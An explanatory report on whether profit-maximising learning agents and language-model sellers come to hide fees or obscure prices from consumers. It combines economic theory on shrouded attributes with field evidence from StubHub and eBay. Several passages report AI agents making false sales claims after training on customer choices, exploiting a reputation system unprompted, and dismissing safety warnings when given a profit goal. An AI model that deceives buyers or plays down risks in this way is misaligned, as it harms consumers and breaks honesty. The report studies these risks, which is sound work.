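# Do profit-seeking learning agents discover consumer obfuscation without being told to?

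## What would it mean for a learning agent to discover consumer obfuscation?

Consumer obfuscation is any seller practice that makes the full price or terms of an offer harder to see, understand or compare. Shops did this long before the internet, but sellers now let software set prices, design pages and talk to customers, and they usually give it a number to increase, such as profit per visitor. If hiding part of a price raises that number, the software may end up hiding it even though nobody at the company asked it to.

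Suppose a holiday-rental website charges $130 a night plus a compulsory $60 cleaning fee, so a two-night stay costs $320. The site's software tests two pages. One shows $320 from the start, and the other shows $130 a night and adds the $60 on the payment screen. Each page gets 1,000 visitors, of whom 40 book from the first page and 46 from the second. The site earns $50 on each booking, so the software records a profit of $2.00 per visitor for the first page and $2.30 for the second, and it sends more and more visitors to the second. It records only bookings and profit, which don't distinguish a guest who knowingly accepted the fee from one who overlooked it.

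The figures are invented, but the fee is familiar. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, use the same example in guidance on the FTC's *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees*. Since May 2025, the rule has required the advertised total for a holiday rental to include any compulsory cleaning fee. Someone at the imaginary company designed both pages, though, which raises the question of what the software discovered.

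### The practices, and which of them need a lie

Shrouding means hiding the price of an add-on or later charge that some buyers fail to take into account. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, define a shrouded attribute as one that a firm hides even though it could reveal it at almost no cost. In their example, manufacturers advertise the low price of an ink-jet printer, but the cartridges cost ten times as much over the printer's life, and only 3 percent of owners say they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. A naive consumer chooses a printer without thinking about ink, while a sophisticated consumer foresees the cost and avoids part of it, for instance by printing in draft mode.

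Drip pricing shows a low first price and reveals mandatory fees later in the purchase, as the rental site does on its late-fee page. The alternative is an all-in price, which includes every mandatory charge from the start. Under *Providing clear and accurate information about prices*, from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a charge is mandatory if the customer must pay it to buy the product. Foresight helps customers less here than it does with ink, because a guest who expects the cleaning fee still has to pay it.

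Sellers can also show every price and still block comparison. *Search and Obfuscation in a Technologically Changing Retail Environment* (Ellison and Ellison) describes a search for ibuprofen on Amazon. The first nine products contain the same active ingredient but differ in tablet strength, pack size and packaging, so sorting them by price is useless. Mattress makers also hinder comparison by giving nearly identical mattresses a different model number at each retailer. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) isolates this kind of obfuscation in a simulated subscription market. A seller can state its fee rules directly, shuffle the clauses, or quote annual and per-100-unit amounts that the buyer has to convert. The total payment is the same in each case, and the buyer can see every term.

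A dark pattern, also called deceptive design, is an interface that steers users into choices against their interest. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) gives the example of a shopping site that "sneaks" services into the customer's cart so that the customer may pay for them without noticing. Dark patterns overlap with the pricing practices, since showing a fee late requires a page that delays it, but they also include countdown timers and hard-to-find cancellation buttons.

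Firms can do most of this without making a false statement. The printer maker, the ibuprofen seller and Ning's subscription firm can all keep to the truth. So can the rental site, although nobody can book at its $130 price, and regulators no longer accept the literal truth of such prices as a defence. The FTC rule prohibits omitting mandatory fees from the advertised price and separately prohibits misrepresenting what a fee is for. A hotel that displays its full total but never spends its "environmental fee" on the environment breaks only the prohibition on misrepresentation.

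Some dark patterns create false beliefs, while others withhold information. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) reports 1,818 instances from a search of about 11,000 shopping websites and classes 234 of them as deceptive. A discount advertised as expiring soon that restarts when the user reloads the page creates a false belief. A charge that appears only at the end of checkout is instead classed as "hides information". The distinction isn't sharp, because the paper also counts an omission as deceptive if it leaves the user believing something false. Still, an experimenter who checks a software seller only for untrue sentences will miss most of what the rental site does. Catching the seller lying about a product also doesn't show that it hides prices.

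### Four kinds of agent

The simplest learning agent considered here is a bandit algorithm, which tries several options and shifts toward those with the highest observed reward. The reward is the number its owner built it to increase. The algorithm does not need a model of why buyers behave as they do. *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (2024) simulates a seller that works this way. In each round, the seller picks one of two prices at random, weighted by its current odds, charges that price to all buyers, observes the average result of their decisions and adjusts the odds. An ordinary A/B test, which shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors, becomes a basic bandit once software reads the results and redirects traffic automatically.

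Q-learning adds memory of the situation and concern for the future. It belongs to reinforcement learning, a family of methods that, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, estimate the value of actions from sampled outcomes and need no prior description of how the environment works. A Q-learner keeps a table with one estimate of long-run reward for each action in each situation. After every step it revises a single entry:

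new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on the future, both between 0 and 1. The sellers in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) use an α of 0.15, so one observation moves an estimate 15 percent of the way toward the new figure. Early on, a Q-learner often picks actions at random. Later it shifts toward the actions with the highest estimates, as *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) describes.

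The term for the future matters a good deal for hidden fees. If annoyed guests leave bad reviews, a page that reveals the fee late may earn more today and less next month. A bandit that counts only today's profit cannot take the later loss into account, but a Q-learner can if the situation it observes includes the review score. Q-learning is slow, however. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* treats a run as settled only when both sellers' best strategies have stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row, or after a billion rounds, and *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) calls real-time learning in actual markets impractical. Researchers therefore train Q-learners on simulated buyers, mostly to study whether independent sellers learn supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the competitive level. In an experiment on hidden fees, the programmer would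 have to decide how many of the simulated buyers are naive, and much of the result would depend on that decision.

Language models trained on sales results learn by trial and error too, but they have already been trained on a large amount of human writing. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, gave a model product descriptions from Amazon and had it write competing sales pitches for the same product. Twenty simulated customers, played by another language model, chose the pitch they preferred. They then discarded the losing pitch and trained the model on the winning one. This procedure reinforces whatever the winning pitches have in common, including false claims if those help sell the product.

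A language model can also act as a seller without such training. Its operator prompts it to earn a profit and gives it tools for setting prices or answering customers. The model may adapt within a run by reading its own notes and sales figures, but the sales do not change the model itself. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), language-model agents in a simulated online market exploited weaknesses in the reputation system without being explicitly told to. Any knowledge they had about cheating a reputation system came from before the simulation began.

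### Selecting, inventing and recalling

The word "discover" can mean three different things, and the rental site's software discovered the hidden fee only in the weakest sense, by selecting it from a menu that its designer supplied. Bandits and Q-learners in pricing research normally work this way. The sellers in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* either take the price with the best current estimate or draw one at random from a fixed list, and training cannot add an action to that list. The software's selection still shows that a profit signal alone is enough to favour the hidden fee over the all-in price. But a person had already thought of showing the fee late, perhaps just to make the first page less cluttered.

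Inventing is a stronger achievement. The agent acts in an open set of possibilities, for example by writing the page's text and code, and arrives at a practice that nobody listed. Many cases fall in between. For example, a bandit algorithm that controls five font sizes, six positions for the fee and four lengths of checkout can choose from 120 pages. The page that hides the fee best may be a combination that no engineer pictured, even though each setting looked harmless on its own.

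A language model may instead recall the practice from human text seen in training. Consumer advice, marketing manuals and legislation all explain drip pricing, some in enough detail to copy, so a prompted model that adds a fee late in the purchase may be applying common knowledge. The harm to the guest is the same either way, but recall would show only that a profit goal can bring out a known trick. It would leave open whether profit pressure could have produced the trick without examples.

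Training on sales results makes it hard to tell invention from recall. Before El and Zou trained their two models, one misrepresented the product in roughly 1 percent of sales pitches and the other in roughly 2 percent. Training on customers' choices can make such misrepresentation more frequent without the model inventing anything. To separate the two, an experimenter would need either a market whose profitable trick has no counterpart in human commerce or a model whose training text didn't describe such tricks, and both are hard to arrange.

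### What a convincing test needs

Even if hidden fees would be profitable, an agent may not find them. Ning makes this point about AI buyers that misread complicated offers, arguing that a profitable error does not establish that any seller will discover or exploit it. Establishing that requires observing a seller learn or act.

The seller in such a test must have an honest option with the same total price, as on the rental site, where both pages charge $320. If the page that reveals the fee late were also cheaper overall, its success could be due to the lower price rather than the concealment. The agent's starting point also matters, because an agent that begins with the late fee and leaves it there may only be keeping a default.

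The behaviour must also be uninstructed, meaning that neither the reward nor the prompt names or requests the practice. A tool labelled "add fee at checkout" can hint at it, as can a prompt that casts the agent as a ruthless trader. The experiment in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) meets this condition well because the researchers did not design the setting to elicit misconduct. Language-model agents ran competing businesses and emailed one another, and a classifier marked 12.6 percent of 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims. However, the recipients were other businesses' agents, not consumers, and the paper presents its figures as a descriptive baseline for later intervention studies.

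Harm to buyers needs its own measurement, because a late fee that everyone anticipates may cost them little. The natural measure is consumer surplus, the value of what the buyer gets minus the full payment, compared with the surplus from the best offer available. Counting mistakes is a poor substitute, because buyers who make fewer mistakes can still lose more money if those mistakes are expensive. In Ning's market, AI buyers with a calculator chose the best offer 84 percent of the time, against 69 percent for AI buyers who received verified totals. Yet when Ning let the sellers in the model choose prices and formats strategically, the worst-case surplus was about 20 units higher with verified totals. That difference is uncertain, because the range Ning obtains by resampling the scenarios includes zero.

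Finally, the experimenter has to show that the profit objective caused the behaviour, which requires a comparison condition. The experimenter can run a bandit twice, rewarding it for profit in one run and consumer surplus in the other. The bandit can also be tested on buyers who notice every fee, where its preference for the late-fee page should disappear. A company can randomise real visitors between the pages, as the ticket reseller StubHub did with its fees, though this measures how buyers respond, not what an agent would choose. For a model trained on sales, the experimenter needs at least to compare its behaviour before and after training. Training a second copy on randomly chosen pitches would show whether the customers' preferences caused the harm or any further training would have.

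For prompted models, the best template comes from outside retail. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight language models on company documents containing ambiguous warnings about safety or compliance. The prompts differed only in whether they included a paragraph telling the model to maximise profitability, and none asked it to play down risks. Adding the paragraph raised the share of judgments dismissing the warning by 6.8 percentage points. The paragraph also cautioned against needless escalation, so a further study on four models removed that caution. The profit goal alone still produced a shift of 8.3 points, while an equally forceful safety goal produced a shift of 0.6 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Growth and efficiency goals each shifted judgments by 9.7 points, which suggests that the effect came from having a business objective in general,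 not from profit specifically.

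## When does hiding a price pay, according to economic theory?

The imaginary rental site earned more by showing its cleaning fee late, but it had no competitors. According to a standard argument, hidden prices should disappear in a market with rivals. A traveller who finds no parking price on a hotel's website can reason that a hotel with cheap parking would have advertised it, so the price is probably high. The hotel with the cheapest parking therefore publishes its price. Travellers then expect even higher prices from the hotels that haven't published, so the next cheapest publishes too, and so on until every price is public. The argument only works if buyers notice that a price is missing, and Gabaix and Laibson modelled what happens when some don't.

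### A hotel with a hidden parking fee

Suppose several hotels each spend $80 to supply a room, and every guest arrives by car. Parking costs the hotels nothing to provide. They can charge up to $20 for it, because above that price guests would complain or find a last-minute alternative. A guest who thinks about parking before the trip can avoid the fee, for example by parking on a distant side street, but the inconvenience is as bad as paying $5. Sixty percent of guests are naive and compare only room prices. The other 40 percent are sophisticated and assume that a hotel that doesn't mention parking charges the full $20.

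Each hotel sets a room price and a parking price and decides whether to advertise the parking price, which it can do for free. Guests then choose a hotel, and the sophisticated ones decide whether to avoid the fee. Naive guests learn about the fee on arrival and pay it.

Let p be the room price, c the cost of the room, Q the cap on the parking fee, e the trouble of avoiding it and a the share of naive guests. Only two parking prices make sense. If the fee is no higher than e, everyone pays it, so the best fee in that range is e itself, and the hotel advertises it so that sophisticated guests know it isn't worth avoiding. If the fee is above e, only naive guests pay, so the hotel may as well charge Q and keep quiet. Its average profit per guest is

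honest: p + e − c

hidden: p + aQ − c

A given room price attracts the same number of guests whether or not the hotel hides the parking fee. Naive guests look only at p. Sophisticated guests expect to spend p + e, since they either pay a fee of e or go to trouble worth e. Hidden parking brings in an average of aQ per guest and honest parking brings in e, so hiding pays when aQ is greater than e, or when a is greater than e/Q. In the example, the threshold is 5/20, or 0.25. With 60 percent of guests naive, hidden parking brings in an average of $12 per guest, compared with $5 for honest parking.

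Competition then determines the room price. Guests differ slightly in which hotel they like, perhaps because of its location, so a hotel that charges a little more than its rivals does not lose everyone. Let D(x) be the probability that a guest picks a hotel whose offer looks x dollars better than the others. If the rivals charge p*, the hotel's profit per potential guest is

(p + aQ − c) × D(p* − p)

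Raising the room price by a dollar earns one more dollar from each guest who still comes but drives some guests away. The two effects balance when the profit per guest equals D(0)/D′(0), where D′ is the slope of D. This ratio is the markup m, which shrinks toward zero as guests become readier to switch. Setting p + aQ − c equal to m gives

p = c + m − aQ

With a markup of $4, the room price is 80 + 4 − 12 = $72, which is less than the room costs to supply. A naive guest pays $92 in total. A sophisticated guest pays $72 and puts in effort worth $5 to avoid the parking fee, for a total of $77. If every hotel were honest, the same calculation would give a room price of $79 and a parking fee of $5, so everyone would pay $84.

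The hotels earn an average of $4 per guest whether or not they hide the fee. When they hide it, they make $12 on each naive guest and lose $8 on each sophisticated one, which averages 0.6 × $12 − 0.4 × $8 = $4. Competition returns the hidden revenue to guests through a lower room price, but it doesn't remove the hidden fee.

### Why an honest rival loses the guests it educates

In 1995, the economist Carl Shapiro expected competition to counter hidden prices, because a firm could win customers by telling them what its rivals' extras cost and offering a lower total price. In the example, an honest hotel could offer a room with free parking for $84 and advertise that the others charge $20 to park.

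A naive guest who sees the advertisement learns about the parking fee and can now avoid it. He would have paid $92 at one of the other hotels, but now he can book the $72 room there, park on the side street and spend $77 in all. That is less than the honest hotel's $84, so he stays where he was unless he strongly prefers the honest hotel's location. Even if the honest hotel gave up its whole markup and charged $80, it would still be $3 too expensive. To match $77, it would have to sell below cost, with no parking revenue to cover the loss.

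Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. The educated guest saves $15 and his hotel loses the $20 fee, but the hotel that paid to educate him gains nothing. A hotel that hides its fee has no reason to teach its own guests either, because fewer of them would pay the $20 if the hotel advertised the fee and kept charging it.

The curse doesn't depend on the particular numbers. A sophisticated guest spends c + m − aQ + e at a hotel that hides the fee and c + m at an honest one, so she prefers the hotel that hides it whenever aQ is greater than e. Hiding the fee is profitable under the same condition, so whenever there are enough naive guests to make it profitable, sophisticated guests prefer the hotels that do it.

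The hotels would like to turn away these sophisticated guests, who each cost them $8, but they can't tell them from naive guests at booking.

### Compulsory fees, and markets that could go either way

All of this assumes that informed guests can avoid the fee with little effort, but the rental site's cleaning fee was compulsory. When every guest must pay the $20, competition lowers the room price by the full $20, to $64, so naive and sophisticated guests both pay $84 in total. No guest wastes effort avoiding the fee or subsidises another.

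The threshold also disappears when the charge is unavoidable. Gabaix and Laibson find that hiding it is then the only equilibrium, as long as some buyers are naive and advertising can't reach all of them. In an equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing only its own choices. A hotel that moved part of the fee into its room price would look more expensive to naive guests and no cheaper to anyone else. But the model assumes that everyone books a room. The hidden fee harms anyone who would have stayed home had they known the total price, even though competition has returned all of the fee revenue through lower room prices.

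With an avoidable fee, the same guests can sometimes support two stable outcomes, one where hotels advertise their parking prices and one where they hide them. Suppose one hotel's advertisement educates three-quarters of the market's naive guests. If the other hotels are already advertising, only 15 percent of guests remain naive. A hotel that hid its fee and charged them $20 would bring in an average of $3 per guest, less than the $5 from an honest fee, so no hotel wants to start hiding. If all the hotels are hiding their fees, 60 percent of guests are naive, and no hotel wants to start advertising.

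In general, both equilibria exist when the share of naive buyers is above e/Q before any firm advertises and below it afterwards. An experiment with several sellers can then give different results with the same buyers, depending on how the sellers begin. If the advertisement reached only half of the naive guests, 30 percent would remain naive. Hiding fees would then earn $6 even if rivals were honest, and even a small advertising cost would make hidden fees the only stable outcome.

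### Who pays for whom

Naive guests are $8 worse off in the hidden market than in an honest one, while sophisticated guests are $7 better off. Most of what naive guests lose goes to sophisticated guests, but the average guest is still $2 worse off. That $2 is the value, averaged over all guests, of the trouble the sophisticated 40 percent take to avoid parking that costs the hotel nothing to provide.

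*Consumer Protection and Contingent Charges* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2012) applies a version of the model to British bank accounts. Banks charged nothing for accounts in credit but a lot for unauthorised overdrafts. In 2006, more than three-quarters of accounts incurred no charge for insufficient funds, yet these charges made up over 30 percent of current-account revenue. Customers who avoided the charges got free banking partly at the expense of those who paid them.

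In their version, the bank doesn't choose whether to hide the charge. Naive customers ignore it however prominently the bank displays it, because they don't expect to go overdrawn. If providing the overdraft costs the bank nothing, the threshold is the same as before. A seller can therefore exploit a charge that customers ignore without concealing anything, and displaying the price helps only if it changes what customers expect to pay.

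The table applies these results to the hotels. The totals for sophisticated guests include the $5 of trouble where they avoid the fee.

| Market | Room price | Naive guest's total | Sophisticated guest's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% naive, fee capped at $20 | $72 | $92 | $77 |
| 50% naive, fee capped at $20 | $74 | $94 | $79 |
| 20% naive, fee capped at $20 | $79 | $84 | $84 |
| 60% naive, fee capped at $10 | $78 | $88 | $83 |
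| 60% naive, fee capped at $8 | $79 | $84 | $84 |
| 60% naive, compulsory $20 fee | $64 | $84 | $84 |

Educating a few naive guests helps them but hurts all the other guests, both sophisticated and naive. When the naive share falls from 60 to 50 percent, fewer people pay the hidden fee, so hotels raise the room price by $2. Education benefits naive guests as a group only when it pushes their share below 25 percent and the hotels switch to honest prices.

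Cutting the cap on the fee from $20 to $10 saves naive guests $4 and costs sophisticated guests $6, while the average total stays at $86. With a cap of $8, the threshold rises to 0.625, hiding the fee is no longer profitable, and the wasted effort disappears. Armstrong and Vickers find that a warning just before the charge can work like a lower cap, because the bank then has to keep the fee below the cost of paying some other way.

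### How hidden fees can raise profits

In this model, the hotels earn $4 per guest with or without hidden fees, although each would lose money if it alone were honest. In other models, there are markets where competition doesn't return the hidden revenue to customers.

Ellison, in *A Model of Add-On Pricing* (2005), considers two firms whose customers all foresee the price of the add-on. Some customers are bargain hunters, who switch firms to save a little money and rarely buy add-ons. Others are less sensitive to price and buy add-ons more readily. When the two groups are fairly similar, everyone buys the add-on and hiding its price has no effect. Ellison compares this outcome to one in which each firm announces a price $17 below what it will charge.

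When the groups differ more, hidden add-on prices make price cuts less attractive, because a cut attracts mostly bargain hunters. In the hotel example, at a room price of $72, the hotel makes $12 on a guest who pays for parking and loses $8 on one who doesn't. If only 40 percent of the guests attracted by a price cut pay for parking, the hotel gains nothing from them, since 0.4 × 12 equals 0.6 × 8. Hotels would therefore stop cutting prices before reaching $72, and their profits would be higher than $4.

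Ellison acknowledges that his result is weak if advertising is free, because either firm could then gain by announcing a slightly cheaper add-on and taking the other's most profitable customers. With rational buyers like these, prices stay hidden only if add-on prices are expensive or difficult to advertise. He suggests that a hotel would struggle to convey that its restaurant is slightly less overpriced than a competitor's. The other explanation for hidden prices is that some buyers are naive, and an advertisement would also alert those who were overpaying.

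Profits can also survive because the visible price can't fall far enough to offset the hidden charges. Suppose a bank account costs £60 a year to run and overdraft charges bring in £80 on average. Competition would push the price of the account to minus £20, so banks would pay people to open one. If banks can't do that, the account is free and they keep the £20. Armstrong and Vickers offer this as an explanation of free banking in Britain.

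*Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) studies this situation in more detail. In its model, buyers cannot avoid the fee, and any firm can reveal every firm's fee to every buyer at no cost, which makes disclosure as easy as possible. But firms cannot lower the visible price below a floor. For example, a credit card that paid people to sign up would attract customers who took the money and never used the card.

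Suppose the hotels can't advertise a room below $70 and add a compulsory hidden fee of $20. Each booking then earns 70 + 20 − 80 = $10. Suppose also that a fully informed guest would pay at most $82 for the room before preferring to stay at home. A hotel that reveals all the fees can charge $82 in total and take the whole market, earning $2 per guest. With four equal hotels, each has a quarter of the guests and earns the equivalent of $2.50 per guest in the market, so none of them speaks up. With six hotels, each earns only about $1.67, and revealing the fees pays. More formally, a firm with market share s keeps quiet if

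s × (price floor + hidden fee − cost) ≥ informed buyers' maximum price − cost

More competition therefore leads hotels to reveal their fees, but only when informed guests value the room at more than it costs to provide. If they would pay at most $78 for a room that costs $80 to provide, a hotel that revealed its fees could sell the room only at a loss. The right-hand side is then negative, and the fee stays hidden no matter how many hotels compete. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that deception is most secure for products that buyers would reject if they understood the price.

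A better alternative can even protect a bad product. Heidhues and colleagues apply their model to mutual funds, where sophisticated investors can buy a cheap fund that tracks the market. If the seller of an expensive, actively managed fund explained its fees, it would mostly send its customers to the cheap fund. Sophisticated investors have already left the expensive fund, so they put no pressure on its fees.

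Sellers can keep the profit without a price floor if they know which of their customers are naive. In Johnen's *Dynamic Competition in Deceptive Markets* (2015), firms learn this from their customers' purchase histories. A firm can then offer its sophisticated customers a higher visible price than it offers its naive ones. A rival lacks the data to tell the two groups apart, so if it tries to lure the naive customers away, it also attracts the sophisticated ones, who are ready to leave and unprofitable to serve. The rival therefore holds back, and the first firm keeps profiting from its naive customers. As a remedy, Johnen proposes sharing the data with all firms so that they can compete for naive customers directly.

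### Making offers hard to compare

Some buyers overlook the fees discussed so far. Offers that are merely hard to compare, like the ibuprofen packs on Amazon or Ning's reworded subscription terms, work differently, as a model by the economist Hal Varian shows. Armstrong and Vickers contrast his model with hidden charges.

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them $80, and buyers will pay up to $100. Some buyers compare both prices and choose the lower one. The rest pick a seller at random. A seller that charges $100 while its rival charges less still gets half of the random buyers and earns $20 on each. Each seller can always earn that much, and competition for the buyers who compare keeps it from earning more. In equilibrium, both sellers vary their prices unpredictably, and every price they use yields the same expected profit. The average price paid is $90 if half of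 all buyers compare and $95 if only a quarter do.

Complicated terms raise prices in this model because some buyers stop comparing offers and choose at random. The buyers who still compare are also worse off, because sellers have less reason to offer low prices. All buyers therefore benefit when some compare offers, whereas with hidden fees, sophisticated buyers benefit when others are naive.

A seller that is rarely the cheapest has the most to gain from a tariff that nobody can compare. When a customer who would have compared prices gives up and chooses between two sellers at random, the more expensive seller gains half a customer on average and the cheaper one loses half. Balzer and Young (2026), in *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, cite Spiegler (2006) and Carlin (2009) for the result that competition can increase obfuscation, and with it the harm to consumers.

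### When buyers can wise up

The models above assume a fixed share of naive buyers. In Balzer and Young's model, buyers can become sophisticated by putting in time and effort, and they have more reason to do so when the contracts on offer make mistakes more costly.

Balzer and Young give the example of a loan with low minimum repayments and the option to repay early. A naive borrower expects to repay early but makes only the minimum payments and accumulates interest. If the lender reduces the minimum further, it earns more from each borrower who makes this mistake, but more borrowers will stop to think before signing. They call the loss per naive buyer the depth of exploitation and the share of buyers who remain naive its reach.

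The more a seller takes from each naive buyer, the more buyers find it worthwhile to learn how to avoid the loss. Suppose a single seller takes x dollars from each naive buyer, up to $20, and the cost of learning is spread evenly across buyers from $0 to $20. Buyers learn when their cost is below x, so the share who remain naive is 1 − x/20. The seller earns x(1 − x/20) per buyer, which is highest at x = 10, where half the buyers are naive and the seller earns $5 per buyer. If nobody could learn, the seller would take the full $20. Balzer and Young prove more generally that buyers' ability to learn can reduce the depth of exploitation but never eliminates it.

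Competition can remove this restraint. A single seller limits its exploitation because going further would make some of its naive customers sophisticated. A competing firm has to make its contract look as attractive as possible to naive buyers, or a rival will take them. If it offered gentler terms that looked less attractive, it would lose those buyers without keeping the market naive. Exploitation can therefore be deeper under competition than under monopoly, and in some cases buyers are worse off overall. In those cases the number of naive buyers does not rise and may fall, so an observer could wrongly conclude that the market is educating its customers.

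The model makes a strong assumption about buyers, that they misjudge the contract but still respond correctly to how much the misjudgement will cost when they decide whether to investigate. Balzer and Young reply that people may know they are prone to such mistakes without knowing which one they are making, or that experience and advice may have the same effect over time. Either way, the restraint is weakest for small charges, because they give buyers little reason to investigate.

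Firms can profit from some hidden costs even when customers aren't naive. Nguyen (2025), in *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer*, models free trials that turn into paid subscriptions. All customers know that they may forget to cancel and that a longer trial makes forgetting more likely. A longer trial earns the firm more from people who forget, but it deters more people from signing up. The firm chooses a length that balances these two effects, and it still earns money from forgetting.

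### When theory predicts honest prices

For an avoidable fee, the clearest prediction is the naive share above which hiding the fee earns more than disclosing it, which is 25 percent in the hotel example. If 20 percent of guests are naive, hiding the parking fee earns an average of $4 per guest, less than an honest $5 fee. A pricing agent that hid the fee from those guests would be giving up profit, while one that hid it only above the threshold would be behaving as the model predicts. An experimenter can also cross the threshold by changing the cap. With 60 percent of guests naive, the honest fee earns more once the cap falls below about $8.33, which is e divided by a. Comparing profits doesn't show whether a simple learning algorithm would find the better option.

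Repeat purchases favour honesty if buyers learn quickly. Suppose each guest stays four nights, and both the fee and the effort of avoiding it apply every night. An honest hotel collects $5 a night from everyone, or $20 per guest. If naive guests pay the hidden $20 fee on the first night and avoid it afterwards, hiding brings in an average of only 0.6 × $20 = $12 per guest. If they take two nights to learn, hiding brings in $24, which is more than the honest hotel earns. Gabaix and Laibson expect any particular hidden fee to fade as customers learn about it, but new customers arrive, old ones forget, and firms invent new fees. An experiment that draws new buyers every round removes this incentive to be honest.

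Showing the full price should also be profitable when advertising is cheap and most buyers are sophisticated, because a firm can then win customers by announcing a lower add-on price. The same should be true when customers want different add-ons, because firms then advertise theirs to attract the people who want them. If firms can't lower the visible price below some floor, they should show full prices only when there are many firms and the product is worth at least what it costs to make.

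Compulsory fees like the rental site's have no such threshold, so a small minority of naive buyers is enough to keep them hidden unless one firm's advertisement can reach every buyer. If it can, and competition can push the visible price low enough to offset the whole fee, Heidhues and colleagues find that hidden and all-in pricing are both stable and equally profitable, so a seller has no profit motive to prefer all-in pricing.

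## Do real buyers spend more when prices are hidden?

A profit-seeking agent can learn to hide prices only if buyers' behaviour makes that profitable. The economic models assume that some buyers are naive, while field experiments measure how buyers actually respond, and therefore what an algorithm selling to them would learn from its profits.

### The StubHub experiment

StubHub is an American website where people resell tickets to concerts and sports events. Sellers set the list prices, and StubHub adds a compulsory buyer fee of about 15 percent, plus shipping for some tickets. In January 2014, the site began showing prices with fees included. Between 19 and 31 August 2015, it ran an experiment with several million users, in which half of its US visitors saw the fees only late in the purchase. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses the results.

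Visitors in the all-in group saw the full price of every ticket from the start, with a notice that it included all charges. Visitors in the late-fee group saw only list prices while they browsed and learned the total when they reviewed their order. Each ticket cost the same in both groups.

Users who saw the fees late spent almost 21 percent more and were 14 percent more likely to buy something. On 1 September, StubHub began showing fees late across the whole site.

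StubHub found the effect with an ordinary A/B test. People had designed both versions, as on the rental site, and StubHub only had to assign visitors at random and compare revenue. A bandit algorithm rewarded for revenue would have moved toward the same version. But smaller sellers would find the effect harder to detect. If about 4 percent of visitors book, as on the rental site, a seller needs roughly 20,000 visitors to each page for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 14 percent increase at the usual level of statistical significance. The rental site's difference of 46 bookings against 40 could easily have been luck.

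StubHub's browsing records help explain the extra sales. Late-fee visitors were 19 percent more likely than all-in visitors to click on a ticket. Once they reached the final page and saw the total, they were 45 percent less likely to buy than all-in visitors at the same point. The fee therefore surprised or deterred many of them. Sales rose anyway, which implies that late-fee visitors reached the final page roughly twice as often.

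Blake and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to spend $100. If listed prices include fees, she picks a $100 ticket, but if fees are added at checkout, she picks a ticket listed at $100 and then finds that it costs $115. To stay within her budget, she would have to go back and find one listed at about $87. Fewer than a quarter of visitors who saw fees only at checkout went back to look for something cheaper. Those who did had to work out the fee for each new ticket or go through checkout again to see it.

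Late fees also led people to buy better seats. Late-fee buyers spent 5.4 percent more on average than all-in buyers and were more likely to sit in the front rows. These upgrades account for at least 28 percent of the extra revenue. The true share is probably higher, because late fees also brought in buyers who would otherwise have bought nothing. Such buyers tend to choose cheaper tickets, which lowers the average.

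Blake and colleagues measured spending, not consumer surplus, so the 21 percent is not a measure of harm. Nobody paid more for the same seat, and some of the extra money bought a better view. In *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (2021), a news release from the University of California, Berkeley, Blake's coauthor Steve Tadelis nevertheless says the harm to consumers is clear.

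The 2015 test may have exaggerated the difference, because both groups were buying from the same stock of tickets. If late fees merely made people buy sooner, those buyers could have left fewer good tickets for the all-in group. An earlier StubHub test avoids this problem. In 2012, when late fees were standard on the site, StubHub picked 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches at random and showed all-in prices for them. Visitors were about 12 percent less likely to buy tickets to those matches. With so few matches, the estimate is imprecise, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8 percent of the time.

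Hiding a charge doesn't always increase sales. Blake and colleagues discuss a study by Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema, some of whom saw the surcharge for 3D films only at checkout. More of these customers started a purchase, but more dropped out at the end, and the two effects offset each other. The researchers argue that revealing fees late has little effect online because customers can cancel so easily. But cancelling was just as easy on StubHub, so that can't be the whole explanation. An algorithm choosing between the cinema's two pages would have gained nothing by showing the surcharge late.

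### Shipping charges on eBay

An eBay seller can split an auction's minimum price between the opening bid and the shipping charge. Hossain and Morgan, in *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay*, tested whether the split matters by auctioning four copies each of ten music CDs and ten Xbox games. One copy opened at $4 with free shipping, and another opened at one cent with $3.99 for shipping. A bidder who adds the two numbers should treat these auctions as the same, yet the copy with the high shipping charge brought in more money in 16 of 20 pairs. Among the CDs that sold, the average difference was about 21 percent, but for the more expensive Xbox games it was 2 percent.

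They repeated the test with a minimum of $8, split as either $6 plus $2 for shipping or $2 plus $6 for shipping. The higher shipping charge again raised more money for the games but made no systematic difference for the CDs. Eight dollars was more than half the shop price of a CD, and perhaps bidders look more closely at the total when it is near the price elsewhere.

The advantage also depends on hiding the shipping charge. Hossain and Morgan (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, report that it disappeared when they stated the charge explicitly. It also disappeared when eBay began to display shipping charges prominently, and sellers' average revenue appears to have risen after that change. An individual seller can therefore gain by hiding a charge even if sellers as a group earn more when the site displays everyone's charges.

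In *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010) varied both the size of the shipping charge and whether the seller disclosed it. Raising a hidden charge increased revenue, but when the charge was low, the seller earned more by disclosing it. Bidders may have been suspicious when no charge was listed, like the traveller who finds no parking price on a hotel's website. A profit-seeking algorithm selling to these bidders would have learned to disclose low charges.

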